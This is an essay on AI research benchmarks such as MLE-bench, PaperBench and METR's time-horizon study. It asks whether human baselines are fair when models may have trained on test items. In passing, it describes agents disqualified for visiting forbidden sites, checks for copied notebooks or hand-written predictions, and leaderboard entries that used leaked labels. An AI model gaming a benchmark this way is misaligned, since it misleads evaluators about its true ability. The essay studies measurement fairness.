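# Human researchers' prior reading as a fairness standard for AI research benchmarks

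## AI research benchmarks, human baselines and contamination

A benchmark of AI research ability is a fixed set of machine learning tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to measure how much research an AI system can do without help. The system is usually an agent, an AI model set up to work through a task by itself, writing and running code for hours at a time. Interest in the scores comes partly from safety policy. Researchers at OpenAI proposed *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) as measures for the frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie precautions to what a model can do.

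A score on an AI research benchmark is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a test in which the agent must speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves, so 100% would mean that training took no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which gives readers a way to judge whether a score of 60%, for example, is good.

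A human baseline is the score that people reach on a benchmark, used as a yardstick for an AI system's score. A person whose attempt contributes to the baseline is called a baseliner. The comparison is fair only if both sides start on similar terms, including what each has already read. Evaluators routinely worry that a model was trained on the answers, but the human experts have often done some prior reading too.

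### Three kinds of task

A competition task comes from a finished data-science contest. MLE-bench is the standard example. Its contests come from Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions for a hidden test set and a leaderboard ranks them. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed contests, dropped the ones that community members had run, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. One concerns the degradation of mRNA vaccines, another the detection of ink in ancient scrolls. The agent receives the contest's description and data, has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, and hands in a file of predictions. Grading code then works out which medal that file would have earned on the contest's final leaderboard. Kaggle's thresholds depend on how many teams entered, and Chan and colleagues apply the same ones:

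| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

In a contest with 1,500 teams, the top 150 earn at least bronze and the top 13 earn gold. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A perfect result would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests when the benchmark appeared.

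In a replication task, the agent receives a research paper and must rebuild its experiments. PaperBench has 20 of these tasks, all based on papers selected for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent also gets a list of clarifications from the paper's authors. It must write all the code from scratch, without looking at the authors' code, and supply a script that runs everything. The evaluators run that script on a fresh machine and grade the output.

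The grading uses a rubric for each paper, which one of the paper's authors helped to write. A rubric is a tree. At the bottom are small requirements that a submission either meets or does not: that the code for some experiment exists, that it ran, or that its results match the published ones. There are 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Each parent in the tree takes the weighted average of its children,

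score(parent) = Σ wᵢ · score(childᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

and the value at the root is the replication score. If a paper had just two requirements, with weights 2 and 1, a submission that met only the heavier one would score 67%. An AI model does the grading, because a human expert needs tens of hours for a single submission.

A withheld-method task also starts from a paper, but the agent sees only the problem. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) selected five of 1,387 papers from leading 2025 conferences and divided them into 39 sub-tasks. It kept the datasets, evaluation scripts and older comparison methods from each paper's code, but removed the paper's new method. In one task, the agent has to find a better way to split materials-science text into the units a language model reads, with 12 hours, a single GPU and $10 of model calls. The older methods set the lower bound, and the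 paper's result sets a soft upper bound. The normalized score is the agent's score divided by the paper's, so 1 means the agent equalled the paper. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's result.

### Two kinds of human baseline

MLE-bench compares agents with past Kaggle contestants. No one took the benchmark itself, so Chan and colleagues used snapshots of the Kaggle leaderboards from between May and August 2024 as the human baseline. This costs little and provides a large record, but nobody controlled the conditions. Contestants often had weeks or months, while the agent has a day, and many used their own hardware. They also used the methods of their time, which for some contests were those of 2013 or earlier. The test data can also differ, because Kaggle often keeps the original test set private after a contest closes.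 In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new one from the public training data. They expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average", so scores for individual contests may still differ considerably.

ResearchGym uses a similar yardstick, a paper's published result. That result records work that people did earlier for their own purposes, and one can think of it as a leaderboard with very few entries.

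For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues instead recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. They planned three independent attempts at each of four papers, with the same materials that the agents received and nearly the same instructions. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where work continued to 48 hours, the human baseline was 41.4%, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. The model led at first, writing a lot of code in the first hour, but then mostly stalled, while the humans started slowly and pulled ahead after about a day. Recruiting participants gives evaluators far more control than using a leaderboard does, and in principle lets them ask participants what they have read. But recruiting is expensive, so the sample was small. The 41.4% is based on only three papers, and using the best of three attempts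 at each favours the humans.

The agents' scores in these papers are by now history. In 2024 the best agent on MLE-bench won a medal in 16.9% of contests, and in 2025 the best agent in PaperBench's main experiment scored 21.0%. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, make the general point that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. On the public leaderboard that OpenAI keeps for MLE-bench, the top entry as of April 2026 stood at 77.78%, although its developers declare that it used leaked test labels; the best entries without that mark stood at 61.33%. (A leak of this kind is a fault in the task's files. In a contest about requests for free pizza, for instance, one data field gives away the outcome. What a model read in training has nothing to do with it.)

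OpenAI now uses a revised set of 72 problems, which replaces the saturated contests with ones from 2025 and 2026. It scores an agent by its rank among solutions generated beforehand with extra computing power, so the scoring no longer uses the human leaderboard. For replication, the closest recent results come from *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which has 93 tasks from several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average partial score of 59.08% and meets the threshold for full reproduction on 13 tasks. The papers and grading differ from PaperBench's, so the two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable.

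### Contamination and prior exposure

Contamination is a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's questions or answers, which raises its score without a matching gain on new tasks. Chan and colleagues use a similar definition from Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev: "artificially inflated and non-generalizing benchmark performance". Exposure and inflation are distinct, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model (the model before it was trained to be an assistant) the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's well-known Titanic contest, and it reproduced several more. This is good evidence of exposure, but it does not show that the model would build a better predictor of who survived.

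People use the word "contamination" only for models, which makes it awkward for comparing models with people. "Prior exposure" is a neutral term for anything relevant to a task that a person or a model encountered before starting it. Exposure can be item-level, meaning exposure to the particular task or its solution, or domain-level, meaning exposure to the field and to similar tasks but not to this one.

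MLE-bench includes a 2013 contest on audio recordings of right whales. An engineer who has spent years classifying sounds has domain-level exposure to that contest. Contestants usually post write-ups of their solutions after a contest closes, and if she has also read the winner's, her exposure is item-level. A language model trained on textbooks and code about audio likewise has domain-level exposure, which becomes item-level if its training data also includes the winner's write-up.

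The important quantity is the exposure gain, the part of a score that comes from having seen the specific test items and would vanish on a comparable unseen task. Suppose a model scores 60 on contests whose write-ups it trained on and 45 on new contests of equal difficulty. Its exposure gain is 15 points. In principle, one could do the same subtraction for a human engineer.

If an engineer and a model have both read a paper and both do well on a task based on it, evaluators will call the model contaminated but the engineer well prepared. They may even have hired her because she had read it. Training on a document may differ from reading it in a way that justifies the two descriptions. But whether they are justified also depends partly on the task, and that part of the answer would be the same if both candidates were human.

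In a replication task, every candidate receives the paper, so one who has already read it has a head start of some hours but no information the others lack. Prior exposure to the original code, however, could spoil the test. Starace and colleagues note that the code for almost all of the papers in their benchmark is online, and that a model trained on it may have absorbed solutions. They thought this unlikely for the models of early 2025 because the papers were so recent. That argument weakens with each new model, and by 2026 the papers were two years old.

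In a withheld-method task, by contrast, the paper is the answer. A person or model that has already read it only has to make the method work, so the task becomes replication from memory. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked by hand that no hint of the method remained in their files, and they chose papers that had probably appeared after the leading models' training data ended. That choice protects the result for GPT-5, but not for a model whose training data run a year later.

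*NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark of 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals, offers some evidence of how much it helps an agent to see the published method. Without the source paper, Claude Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the published result on 33 of the 90 tasks (36.7%). When given the paper and told to reproduce its method, it came within 5% of the published result or better on 30. The agent still had to implement the method within a limited budget. I would not conclude from this that seeing the paper is no help, because an agent that must follow a given method has a different task from one that can try anything to get the best score. Some of the papers, which date from 2022 to 2025, may also have been in the model's training data. A second result suggests that knowing what kind of method to use helps slightly. Across ten agents, runs that used the same broad family of method as the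 paper matched its result in 37.7% of cases, compared with 29.6% for runs that used a different family. However, the published approach may also be more obvious on easier tasks, which could explain some of that difference.

Competition tasks fall somewhere in between. The contest's description never contains the winning solution, so a write-up reveals much of the solution, as the paper does in a withheld-method task. However, a write-up that appeared after the deadline could not have helped any team on the leaderboard, while an agent that attempts the contest years later may have trained on it. Chan and colleagues grade the agent as if it had competed at the time, and they acknowledge that it brings today's knowledge and tools to the older contests.

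## What human baseliners have read before the test

One reply to worries about contamination is that the human experts have read the material too. This could mean that they have read about the domain or that they have seen the specific test items. The first is certainly true of any competent expert. The second matters more for fairness, because if it were true, the human baseline would be as suspect as the model's score. How well the evidence supports each claim depends on the benchmark.

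### How Kaggle contestants use earlier solutions

Leading Kaggle contestants are open about how much they borrow. The chip maker NVIDIA employs a team of Kaggle Grandmasters, a rank that requires five gold medals, at least one won alone. In a Q&A on the company's blog, one of them, Jean-Francois, recommends reading the top solutions to similar recent contests, the current contest's forum and any relevant papers. He says that "People do not read enough" and that some contests are won by adapting a model someone shared publicly in an earlier contest. His colleague Bo says he reads the top solutions after every contest and learns new tricks each time.

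Pseudo-labelling is one method people pick up this way. A contestant trains a model on the labelled data, uses it to guess labels for extra data, and trains again on both. Another Grandmaster in the post, Chris, learned the technique on Kaggle because none of the books he had read mentioned it. Bo's team used pseudo-labelling in a winning entry.

Philipp Singer gives a similar account in *In conversation with Philipp Singer*, an interview on the website of his employer, the software company H2O.ai. He ranked third in the world on Kaggle at the time. When he enters a contest, he studies earlier solutions to similar problems and reads the relevant papers. He also keeps a toolbox of parts from every contest he has tackled, such as ways to validate a model and track its performance, which leaves him more time for whatever is new in the next one.

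But a person can win without much of this preparation, as Singer himself did. He opened a Kaggle account, made little more than a sample submission, and stayed away for six years. When he came back, he and a colleague entered a contest with no expectations and won. By then he had a PhD in computer science but almost no Kaggle experience. He also says that he prefers new types of problem, where old solutions presumably help less.

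These are first-hand statements by very successful people, published on the blogs of companies that benefit from their reputation. They are good evidence that top contestants study past solutions, but weak evidence that this is why they win, since mid-ranked contestants may read just as much.

Bönisch and Losaria (2025) provide evidence on a much larger scale in *Kaggle Chronicles*, which they note is not peer-reviewed. They extracted the software packages used in more than five million versions of public Kaggle notebooks, documents that combine code with its output. In contest notebooks, XGBoost, a tool for building predictors out of many small decision trees, dominated from 2015 to 2017. LightGBM, a similar tool, then replaced it almost seamlessly. Use of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, grew strongly from 2020. Contestants evidently adopt new methods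 quickly and carry them from one contest to the next. However, package counts cannot show whether people who had entered earlier contests did better in later ones. Contestants may also learn about new packages from many sources other than winners' write-ups.

Sometimes the earlier contest is very close to the later one. MLE-bench includes the Herbarium contests of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and two contests on toxic online comments from the Jigsaw series. A team that entered Herbarium in 2022 could have read how others had approached the two previous editions. If a later edition reused some of the earlier images, a returning team would already have worked with part of the data. An agent that attempts the 2020 edition today could have a model trained on write-ups of all three editions, including the two held after the 2020 teams competed.

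### What contestants and models could have seen

The table shows what was available to a contestant who took part at the time and to an agent whose model finished training years later. Few contestants will have read everything they could, and people outside the developer usually don't know exactly what a model trained on.

| Material | Original contestant, during the contest | Agent with a model trained years later |
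|---|---|---|
| Papers and software of the day | Yes | Yes |
| Methods published after the contest | No | Yes |
| Write-ups of earlier, similar contests | Yes, if there were any | Probably, from training |
| Notebooks and posts shared during the contest | Yes | Possibly, from training; may not look up solutions online |
| Winners' write-ups of this contest | No | Possibly, from training; may not look them up online |
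| Scores for trial submissions | Yes, often for up to five a day | No, only a check that the file is valid |
| Correct answers for the test examples | No | Possibly, from training |

One of the contestant's two advantages in this comparison was the material that others shared during the contest. Bojan, another of the Grandmasters at NVIDIA, tells beginners to run the models that people post and improve them with ideas from the forum. This is a limited form of item-level exposure, because the posts concern the task the contestant is working on. It also affects the human baseline as a whole, because the score needed for a medal goes up if hundreds of teams build on the same good notebook.

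MLE-bench is stricter with agents than Kaggle is with contestants about reusing shared notebooks. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's code with the top 50 notebooks for the contest and disqualify the attempt if its similarity to any of them is above 60%. A contestant who submitted a slightly changed version of a shared notebook would have been using Kaggle as intended. The rule is stricter for agents because the notebooks on the site today often contain successful solutions, some of which may date from after the deadline. None of the medal-winning submissions that Chan and colleagues checked exceeded the threshold.

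Human competitors also had the advantage of feedback. During a contest, Kaggle scores trial submissions on part of the hidden data and shows the results on a public leaderboard. It uses separate data for the final ranking, which stays private until the contest ends. MLE-bench uses the private ranking and gives agents no trial scores. Trial scores are useful but can mislead. Bönisch and Losaria report that in a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by roughly 1.02 to 1.05 because this fit the period used for the public scores. Sales then did not rise as expected, and those teams ranked poorly.

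The agent's advantages come mostly from material that did not exist before the deadline, especially winners' write-ups. Chan and colleagues note that the most popular discussion posts about a contest are typically winners' accounts of their approach, so a model trained on public Kaggle pages may well have seen them. They accept that models could have trained on all public Kaggle material. When they tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the service repeatedly blocked its output as "recitation", meaning it was too close to existing text. This suggests the model had seen some of the material, although standard code that appears in thousands of notebooks might trigger the same filter.

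Some models may even have seen the test answers. The test sets that Chan and colleagues rebuilt usually consist of 10% of the public training data, which Kaggle had published with its labels. The original contestants had those labels too, but Kaggle graded them on other examples. To stop agents from recalling answers, Chan and colleagues require the predictions to come from a separate model that the agent builds. They also check the logs for agents that wrote predictions by hand. These measures deal with copied answers and copied code, but they admit that it is much harder to detect an agent that reuses a winner's general strategy.

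Newer methods help even an agent that has never seen anything about the contest. The right whale contest was held in 2013, four years before the first paper on transformers, so no contestant could have used a transformer, however much they read. Chan and colleagues estimate that, for 22 of the 75 contests, an experienced engineer today could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train the models. Such a solution might not win a medal, but the estimate gives an idea of how much easier some of the older contests have become.

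OpenAI's o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals in Chan and colleagues' tests, more than the five needed to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues give several reasons for caution about that comparison, including that agents could often use more recent technology than the contestants had. In slides for a 2025 conference, they also call comparisons with the human baselines "not apples-to-apples" because their offline version of Kaggle differs from the real one.

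Leading contestants had extensive exposure to the domain and could read other people's ideas about the task while they worked on it, but they could not read the winners' finished accounts of that contest. The contestants' reading therefore does not address the concern that a model trained on those accounts.

### What PaperBench's participants may have read

PaperBench's evaluators could more easily find out what their baseliners had read, because they had recruited the baseliners themselves. Starace and colleagues screened applicants by CV, then by a technical test, and chose eight machine learning PhDs and PhD students from universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Cornell. The eight worked part-time over four weeks and recorded their hours.

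Starace and colleagues assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about replicating. This selects for domain-level exposure, because a specialist in reinforcement learning, for example, will probably feel most confident about a paper in that field. It may also select for item-level exposure, since having read a paper is a good reason to feel confident about it. The papers were highlights of a major conference less than a year before the benchmark appeared, so some participants could easily have come across them.

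Starace and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendices, asking the human participants how well they already knew the papers they were tested on. The participants may have known the papers well or never have heard of them, so it is unknown how much they had read before scoring 41.4%.

None of the participants was replicating a paper whose rubric they had helped to write, since the acknowledgements list both the participants and the authors who helped with the rubrics, and no name appears in both lists. Starace and colleagues suggest that the humans may have started slowly because they were digesting the paper, which someone who already knew it would need to do less. But people also write code much more slowly than models do, so one would expect a slow start even if they already knew the paper.

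The missing information matters more because the human score comes from the best of three attempts at each paper. A participant who had already read the paper or looked through its code was more likely to produce the best attempt. One such participant per paper would be enough to affect the score, though probably by much more if they had studied the code than if they had only read the paper.

For each paper, human participants and AI agents had the same list of forbidden websites, including the authors' own code repository and any other replications online. A program searched the agents' logs for these addresses, and people reviewed the matches. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs as a result. But the rule only covers what a candidate looks up during the attempt, so neither a participant who had read the repository the year before nor a model trained on it would have broken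 the rule.

Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The baseline therefore reflects how researchers work in practice, but the score does not measure human knowledge alone. An assistant trained on a paper's code could pass some of it on to a participant who had never seen it. That probably mattered little in early 2025, when the papers were still recent. If someone repeated the test with 2026 assistants, the human baseline could have the same contamination that evaluators worry about in the agents.

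### METR's baseliners and their lack of context

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, instead wanted baseliners who knew the field but not the particular task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used human attempts mainly to measure how long each task takes. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from choosing the right file, which takes seconds, to projects that take many hours.

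METR used external contractors for the longer tasks. They were professionals with relevant experience (about five years on average across all baseliners), and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners, and it recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the 66 shortest tasks, because its usual setup added several seconds or more to each measurement. The study uses more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

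The rules on AI tools varied. In the largest set of longer tasks, METR excluded attempts that used prohibited AI tools. In a set of seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each, the baseliners had access to AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores.

METR keeps most tasks in the largest set private so that no model trains on them, which also makes item-level exposure unlikely for people. The baseliners lacked what Kwa and colleagues call "context", meaning information that experienced employees use for a task but that is neither in its description nor known to most outside experts. Someone who maintains a software package, for example, may remember similar bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. This is a very specific form of domain-level exposure, because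 the maintainer knows the package and the organisation well but has not seen this bug before.

To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers of one of METR's code repositories and contractors who had never worked on it took to resolve a handful of real issues from that repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, where a missing file had caused an error, the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81, and both solutions received full marks. Another issue's description was a single sentence about a statistical procedure. The maintainer solved it in 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and produced a solution that still needed changes.

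This affects how one should read METR's main measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it with the formula

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)),

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time that the task takes humans, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so the agent succeeds half of the time when t equals h.

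Suppose people with less context take k times as long on every task. The agent's success rates do not change, but every t becomes k · t, so h must become k · h for the formula to fit. If the ratios from the experiment applied everywhere, an agent with a horizon of 90 minutes in contractors' time would have a horizon of only 5 to 18 minutes in maintainers' time. They almost certainly do not, since the experiment was tiny and METR designed its main tasks to need little context. But the experiment shows that a human baseline depends heavily on what the humans already know. The three AI models in it performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

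METR's recordings also show that people cannot always recall what they have learned. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that baseliners spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. These were experienced professionals who had presumably met much of it before. An expert who read a paper two years ago may likewise remember little beyond its main idea. The same could be true of a model, so knowing what a person or model has read is not enough to tell how much of it they can use.

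### Published results as the human baseline

In withheld-method tasks, where the original paper's result serves as the human baseline, the item-level claim cannot be true, because the researchers could not have read about their method before they devised it. They had read the earlier literature. They may also have spent months on the problem and learned from failed attempts, but they did that work as part of the task, without having the answer at the start.

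If evaluators recruited new people to attempt the same tasks, they would need to ask about prior reading before using the results as a baseline. The specialists best qualified to work on a paper's problem are also the people most likely to have read the paper.

At the domain level, the claim that humans have read it too is true for all three types of task, although METR's experiment shows that experts in the same field can differ greatly in how much they know about the setting. At the item level, the claim is false for withheld-method tasks when the baseline is the original paper's result. For competition tasks, it is true only of what people shared while the contest was running. For replication tasks, it may be true, but PaperBench does not report how many participants had read their papers.

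## What it means to hold humans and AI systems to the same standard

Some argue that because evaluators do not mark an engineer down for having read a paper, they should not mark a model down for it either. This argument appeals to equal treatment, which can mean at least four things: both sides follow the same rules during the test, both have the same sources available, both had the same prior exposure to the item, or evaluators can draw equally strong conclusions from both scores about ability on new tasks. A comparison can meet any one of these conditions and fail another.

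### Four meanings of equal treatment

PaperBench illustrates how humans and AI agents can follow the same rules but differ in prior exposure. A participant who had never seen the original code and an agent whose model had been trained on it could both avoid the forbidden websites, yet the agent would start with a large part of the solution.

People and AI agents can also have the same sources but different rules for using them. Suppose evaluators rerun an old Kaggle contest with newly recruited people, and give them and the agent the same folder of popular notebooks. If the evaluators run MLE-bench's similarity check only on the agent's code, people are allowed to submit a lightly edited notebook but the agent is not.

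Equal exposure also does not make two scores equally informative. Suppose an engineer and a model have each seen the winner's write-up for a contest once. The engineer remembers only that the winner averaged the predictions of several networks, while the model can reproduce most of the winner's code. Her score is then mostly her own work, and it is a better guide to how she would do in the next contest than the model's score is to how the model would do. The reverse could be true if she kept notes and the model retained nothing from a page it saw once among billions.

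Two scores can support equally strong conclusions even if the human and the model had unequal prior exposure. Suppose a model trained on a write-up that an engineer never read. If the evaluators measure how much this exposure raised the model's score and subtract that amount, the corrected score is about as good a guide to the model's ability as the engineer's score is to hers.

Which kind of equality matters depends on what the score is for. Entrants in a contest with prize money can reasonably insist on the same rules and sources, because the score decides who gets paid. In a benchmark of research ability, the solution itself, such as another detector for the 2013 whale recordings, isn't needed. People read the score as a forecast of what the system could do on problems that are still open, so equal rules, sources and exposure matter only as far as they increase how much one can conclude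 from each score.

### Splitting a score into ability and exposure gain

The argument is easier to check with numbers. One can divide any observed score into two parts:

observed score = ability on unseen tasks + exposure gain.

"Ability on unseen tasks" here means the score that the same candidate would get on comparable tasks it had not met. Subtracting the human's equation from the AI system's gives

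AI score − human score = (AI ability − human ability) + (AI exposure gain − human exposure gain).

The following figures are invented:

| | Ability on unseen tasks | Exposure gain | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| AI system | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| AI minus human | −5 | +10 | +5 |

The AI system leads by 5 points on the benchmark and trails by 5 points on new tasks. This can happen even if both read the same paper. Shared exposure cancels out of the comparison only if it raised both scores by the same amount, and "they have both read it" is no evidence of that. (Real gains may well be smaller than 15 points: auditing six older models on a multiple-choice knowledge test, Reddy M (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, estimated 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject category.)

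The appeal to human reading has some merit, however. If an evaluator subtracts the AI system's 15 points but leaves the human score alone, the comparison is 45 against 55, and the human seems to lead by 10 points when the true lead is 5. The error equals the human's gain from exposure, so it grows with the amount the baseliners had read. If the baseliners gained more from their reading than the AI system did from its training, even the uncorrected scores would be unfair to the AI system. For example, a human at 40 + 15 and an AI system at 50 + 5 would tie at 55, although the AI system is 10 points better on new tasks.

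In practice, evaluators rarely know either gain exactly. Suppose they know only that the AI system's gain is between 5 and 25 points and the human's is between 0 and 10. If the AI system scores 60 and the human scores 55, the AI system's ability is between 35 and 55 and the human's is between 45 and 55. The AI system could be anywhere from 20 points worse to 10 points better than the human, so its five-point lead on the benchmark doesn't show which of them is better at new tasks.

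The equation holds by definition, but it does not imply that reading a given paper adds a fixed number of points. An expert who would score 95 out of 100 unaided can gain at most 5 points from reading it, while a weaker candidate can gain far more. Some differences in exposure gain may therefore be unrelated to whether the candidate is a person or a machine.

Prior exposure to a domain mostly counts as ability, because it helps with the next contest about as much as with this one. *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025), a study in which language models wrote dictionary definitions, draws the line in a similar place. It would count training on the actual pairs of words and definitions as contamination, but not merely having seen the words in ordinary sentences.

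The size of the exposure gain depends on which new tasks count as comparable. For example, in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of black outlines and asked whether the main outline was closed. People were right 88.39% of the time. A neural network trained on such pictures scored 99.95% on new ones made the same way. When the researchers changed the colour of the lines without retraining the network, its accuracy fell almost to chance, whereas people scored 90.52% on white lines.

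The test pictures were new, so the network had not memorised the answers, but it had apparently learned cues that worked only for pictures of that kind. Funke and colleagues found one such cue by training a second network that could use only small patches of each picture. It still reached close to 90%, partly because the distracting lines were all fairly long, so a loose end on a short line usually meant the outline was open. The first network has no exposure gain if "comparable unseen tasks" means more pictures from the same generator, but most of its advantage disappears if the phrase means any picture in which a person could see a closed shape. Evaluators of research agents face the same choice between new contests much like the old ones and research problems of a new type.

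### Unequal help during the test

A score can also misrepresent ability for reasons unrelated to reading. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person or animal knows or can do, from performance, how it behaves on a particular occasion. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. This suggests that they expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands. The psychologist Chaz Firestone borrows this example from infant research to argue for similar care with machines. He calls a comparison "species-fair" if it does not depend on such incidental limits.

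*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes three ways to hold humans and machines to the same standard. Researchers can place human limits on the machine. In one study, images passed through a model of the human retina before reaching image-recognition networks. The distortions needed to fool the networks then also fooled people who saw the images briefly. Researchers can instead place the machine's limits on people. Some networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they labelled meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Sometimes it is better to give each side a different task that suits it, much as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

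Firestone writes mainly about vision and about machines that fail where people succeed, but each of his methods has a counterpart for prior reading. Evaluators could limit the machine by using a model whose training data ended before the contest ended. They could put people in the machine's position by letting baseliners study the winners' write-ups before they start. Or they could give each side a task it has not seen before. If the two tasks were different, evaluators would have to show that they were equally hard.

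Firestone also mentions the opposite error, "performance without competence", in which a machine succeeds for the wrong reasons. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a student who passes a test by cheating. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet the standard of success "under fair testing conditions". Their preprint (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) had "ideal conditions" instead, which could include having the answers if the aim is a high score. In the published version, they add that fair conditions exclude luck, as when a test's correct answers happen to be very common words.

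Their main concern, however, is that two biases lead researchers to underrate language models. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking the possibility that a model has the ability being tested but failed for another reason. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means assuming that a model's solution cannot be general because it works differently from a human's.

Millière and Rathkopf's best example of auxiliary oversight concerns grammar. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt to match the people's preparation,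 the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

The reanalysis is a strong reason not to compare prepared people with unprepared models. MLE-bench has a similar imbalance, since Kaggle contestants could see scores for their trial submissions and the agents cannot. However, Lampinen's examples only familiarised the models with the type of question. Had he included the test sentences with their answers, a high score would not have been evidence of the models' grammatical ability. His result supports giving a model the same orientation as a person, but not trusting its score if it has already been exposed to the solution.

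Millière and Rathkopf also object that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. In their account, psychologists who study people draw conclusions from both good and bad performance, while those who study language models draw them only from bad performance, which they take to show a lack of ability. An evaluator who blames every high AI score on contamination and accepts every low one at face value would fit this description. Millière and Rathkopf regard the asymmetry as a sign of bias unless it is adequately justified. A measured exposure gain would be a justification, but a general suspicion that models have read everything is a much weaker one.

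The complaint that a model "just remembers" can reflect mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a strategy must resemble human thinking to count as competence. In their preprint, Millière and Rathkopf instead judge a strategy by whether it is robust and general. For example, a model that looks up sums in a memorised table is not competent at addition, because it fails on sums outside the table, but a model that has learned a general procedure is competent even if the procedure is unfamiliar to us. By this standard, a model that recalls thousands of published methods and picks a suitable one for a new dataset has a real research skill, although no person could remember so many. Recalling the winning code for one contest does not demonstrate that skill, because the code, like the table, does not generalise to new problems.

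### The practice that people bring with them

The philosopher Cameron Buckner criticizes what he calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging animals or machines by human standards while exaggerating how well humans perform. For example, researchers have tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then credited the children's success to superior minds.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that the common complaint that neural networks need far more training than people overlooks most of what people learn from. The complaint rests on counts such as the number of Go games played. AlphaGo learned from more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner considers an infant who plays with a new toy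 for ten minutes, which common sense might count as a single example. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images per second, so the infant gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy. The brain may also replay these views in sleep, so Buckner thinks it would be fairer to count tens of thousands of examples.

It is hard to know whether a moment of human vision is equivalent to a training image, and Buckner admits that nobody has a proper way to measure how much learning humans have done. His other example, copying handwritten characters, doesn't require converting between the two. People who can recognise and copy a new character after seeing it once have already spent years reading and writing, which no laboratory recorded. Critics have objected that neural networks can do the same only after extensive earlier training. Buckner argues that this comparison is unfair to the networks until researchers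 know how much practice the human ability depends on.

Buckner's argument is probably the closest that the literature on fair comparison comes to "the humans have read it too". If someone says that PaperBench's participants replicated a paper in 48 hours whereas the model needed a training run on much of the internet, the fair reply is that each participant also needed years of study. But the people in Buckner's example had practice only in the domain. They had seen thousands of characters, though not the one in the test, so his argument does not excuse training a model on the test item. Extending his demand for better accounting to specific test items would mean asking baseliners what they had read.

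Buckner and Firestone differ on how to count experience. Firestone cites research in which people learned a visual problem about whether shapes were the same from six examples, while the best network of its type stayed near chance after a million. He treats this as a difference that remains under a fair comparison. By Buckner's accounting, the count of six leaves out a lifetime of comparing objects. Funke and colleagues likewise list lifelong experience among the advantages people have over an algorithm trained for a single task. That reasonably described the image classifiers they tested, but today's language models have been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Uncounted human practice may still matter in a comparison with such a model, but it is no longer obvious which side prior experience favours.

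### Judging skill against experience

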